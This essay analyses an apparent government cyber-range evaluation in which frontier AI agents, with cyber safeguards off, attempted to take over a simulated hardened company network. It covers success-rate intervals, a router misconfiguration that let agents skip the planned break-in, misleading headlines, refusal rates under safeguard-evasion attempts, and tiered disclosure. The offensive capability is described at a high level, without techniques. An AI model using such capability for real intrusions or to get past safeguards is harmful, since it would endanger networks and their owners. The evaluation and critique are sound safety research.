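GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11 has a lower limit of about 72%. Counting the lost twelfth run as a failure would reduce the limit to about 62%. Leaving the run out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the agent. But longer runs are more likely to hit a fault, and struggling agents tend to run longer, so excluding lost runs can slightly overstate a slow model's success rate.

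GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is stronger evidence of a low success rate when it comes from more attempts. After 12 failures, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and after five it could be as high as 52%.

All these intervals describe further runs on the same network. AISI tested only one hardened network. By the same method, success on one network out of one is compatible with success on as few as 2.5% of such networks, and that limit assumes AISI chose the network at random from the ones readers care about. Running the model another hundred times on Zero Energy would narrow the first interval but would not change the 2.5% limit.

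### The strongest claim the data support

> In all 12 runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, took control of the research domain in a small simulated company network. The network had strong automated defences and no planted attack path, but nobody was monitoring it and one major Windows protection was off. The agent had no credentials, internet access or human help, but a misconfiguration let it reach internal systems without breaking in first. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

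This result is impressive even given all of its conditions, because an unplanned route through three well-designed forests is much harder to find than the route planted in The Last Ones.

According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. The test is relevant to the whole-attack route in OpenAI's threshold, which calls for "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of novelty, since the agents invented techniques that nobody had planted or described. It is also evidence that the agents can work from a high-level goal, although theirs named the account, which is a little more specific than "take over the company".

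The support for "end-to-end" is weaker because the router misconfiguration let the agents skip the break-in that AISI had planned as the start of the attack. Whether the target was "hardened" depends on how much weight a reader gives to the missing protection and patches. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to "fully hardened" targets, and AISI's result doesn't contradict this, since Zero Energy had a standard protection turned off. Zero Energy is therefore good supporting evidence for the Critical rating but wouldn't establish it alone.

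### Two headlines the data do not support

The first is "AI cracks in five hours what experts took five months to build". Gerke makes this comparison in the German headline of *Cybersicherheit ade*, in which an OpenAI model cracks five months of preparation in only five hours. In Benchmark.pl's Polish version, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), ChatGPT takes five hours to break British security that experts spent months building.

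The experts took five months, or about 3,650 hours, which is nearly 700 times as long as the AI took. This ratio doesn't measure their relative speed, because the experts were building a network and the AI was attacking one. As Thesis9 points out, the comparison is between making a test and passing it. To compare the AI with people, AISI would have to give a team of human attackers the same range, starting position and objective, and time them.

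The five-hour figure is also unrepresentative. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The fastest time also depends on how many runs the evaluator makes, because each extra run is another chance at a faster time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) omits the comparison with the builders but still uses the fastest run, as does Constantin's headline.

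A second invented headline, "ChatGPT can hack any well-defended company for $50", combines several other mistakes. AISI didn't test ChatGPT as the public uses it. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates can't be converted into a success rate on Zero Energy, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request, but a network attack may also need the model to accept many requests. The headline is closer to the truth for security professionals whom OpenAI approves to use a version with fewer refusals, though OpenAI monitors them too.

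"Any well-defended company" is wrong as well. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC does think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards, but it adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks. A headline such as "AI could probably break into some British companies, government agency warns" would be accurate and almost as alarming.

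### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI says that readers should treat its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is correct for the models' ability, but not for how they would have performed on the test AISI had planned, because the router misconfiguration made the test easier than intended.

Let S(access, effort) be a model's success rate on Zero Energy. Effort here includes the token budget, the scaffold, the prompts and any human steering. If neither more access nor more effort lowers the success rate, then

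S(internal reach, more effort) ≥ S(internal reach, AISI's effort) ≥ S(external start, AISI's effort)

AISI measured the middle term. The result is a lower bound on what the same model could do with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person directing it, all of which AISI said could improve the results. It is also an upper bound on how the model would have done in the test AISI had planned, where the agents would first have had to break into the external hosts.

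For GPT-5.6 Sol, the floor applies to the success rate. The model failed every run, and AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its rate can't rise. For that model, "floor" has to mean that it could do the job with fewer resources or defeat a harder network.

If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same router fault, as they presumably did, its failures show that the internal access it gave wasn't enough on its own to solve the range. Internet access was off throughout, so the gap between Sol and the Astra models doesn't come from one of them looking up answers.

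Nobody can tell from this test whether a real attack would go better or worse. Real criminals can use the internet, work with colleagues and deceive employees, and AISI's agents could do none of these. But criminals may also face defenders who respond to alarms, which the agents did not.

AISI plans to separate some of this in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another with a foothold inside. If a model succeeds in 12 of 12 runs from inside and 4 of 12 from outside, readers will know that breaking in is still the hard part.

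### Objections to full statements

Most of a full statement doesn't help attackers, because it describes the test and not the method. A criminal gains nothing from learning that the agent had no credentials or that nobody was watching the alarms. But the agents attacked real kinds of Windows software in ways that nobody had planned, and publishing any technique that depends on an unpatched flaw would put other networks at risk. An evaluator can report that the agent found a new flaw, tell the software's maker privately, and publish the details after a fix.

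Secrecy can also hurt defenders. Siddik describes how commercial AI safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff from analysing real attack commands after the July breach, because the filters couldn't distinguish incident response from misuse. Withholding attack details from everyone similarly hinders security teams, who need some of those details to check their own networks.

A stronger objection is that disclosure spoils private tests, because a published solution can contaminate later models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on OpenAI's version with newer flaws, and contamination probably explains part of the difference. But a model would learn little from the completed form for Zero Energy beyond the objective, a list of defences and a router fault that AISI can repair. It would learn far more from a network map or the transcript of a successful run,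 which AISI can keep private.

Keeping a range secret is also less useful after models have solved it. Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, because both solved it in every completed run. The two models can still be compared on time and cost, and the range may be useful for testing weaker models, so there is still some reason to keep it secret.

Filling in the form also takes time, but less than it seems, because the evaluator decides on most of the entries before the first run and software can record others, such as tokens and hours. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs used only about $2,000 worth of the model, but AISI had already spent five months on the range, so a few more hours for a statement add little. Those hours will be a bigger burden for a university team with one researcher and a borrowed range, which could reasonably fill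 in only the lines that affect its main claim.

Checking that the entries are true takes the longest. A test of the routes into the internal network, like the test of network exits that Siddik recommends, might have caught the router fault, but only if someone had thought to try forging a connection. The agents reached the internal systems through forged connections, so a simple check of which machines answered the Kali machine could have shown nothing wrong.

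The last objection is that nobody will read the statement, but it is mainly for people who report on the test and specialists who want to compare it with others. The headlines about five hours do support the objection, since none mentions any of the conditions that made the test easier. However, articles by Constantin, Zorz, Thesis9 and KBY Technologies all reported the misconfiguration, the missing security team and the disabled safeguards within three days of the announcement. They could do so only because AISI had disclosed these conditions.

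### Who sees which details

Evaluators can meet most of these objections by giving different readers different amounts of detail.

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The completed form, with sensitive entries in general terms |
| Government institutes, the model's developer and vetted researchers | Exact prompts, the network map, settings and full transcripts |
| Makers of affected software | Details of any new flaw, immediately and in confidence |

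With tiers, an evaluator that wants an impressive score could move an embarrassing hint into the restricted tier and call it sensitive. A rule that lets evaluators make a public entry less specific, but not delete it, would prevent most of this. "A router misconfiguration gave the agent access to internal systems" is specific enough for a reader to interpret the score without revealing which setting was wrong. For entries that remain vague, an outside body with access to the restricted tier can confirm that the public wording is fair, much as STREAM suggests for dangerous details.

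The public tier also needs a sentence short enough for a journalist to copy. It should keep the conditions that would change a reader's conclusion if they came out later:

> With safeguards off and no human help, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened but unmonitored simulated company network in all 12 runs, after a misconfiguration gave it access to internal systems.

The sentence leaves out the cost, the patch date, the lack of internet access and the missing Windows protection. The last omission is the hardest to justify. If the transcripts show that the agents stole logins that Credential Guard would have protected, the sentence should say that this protection was missing, even if that makes it longer. A security manager will care most about "unmonitored", and someone deciding whether to release the model to the public will look first at "safeguards off". Both readers need the sentence to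 come before the fastest time, because the first number in an announcement often ends up in the headline.
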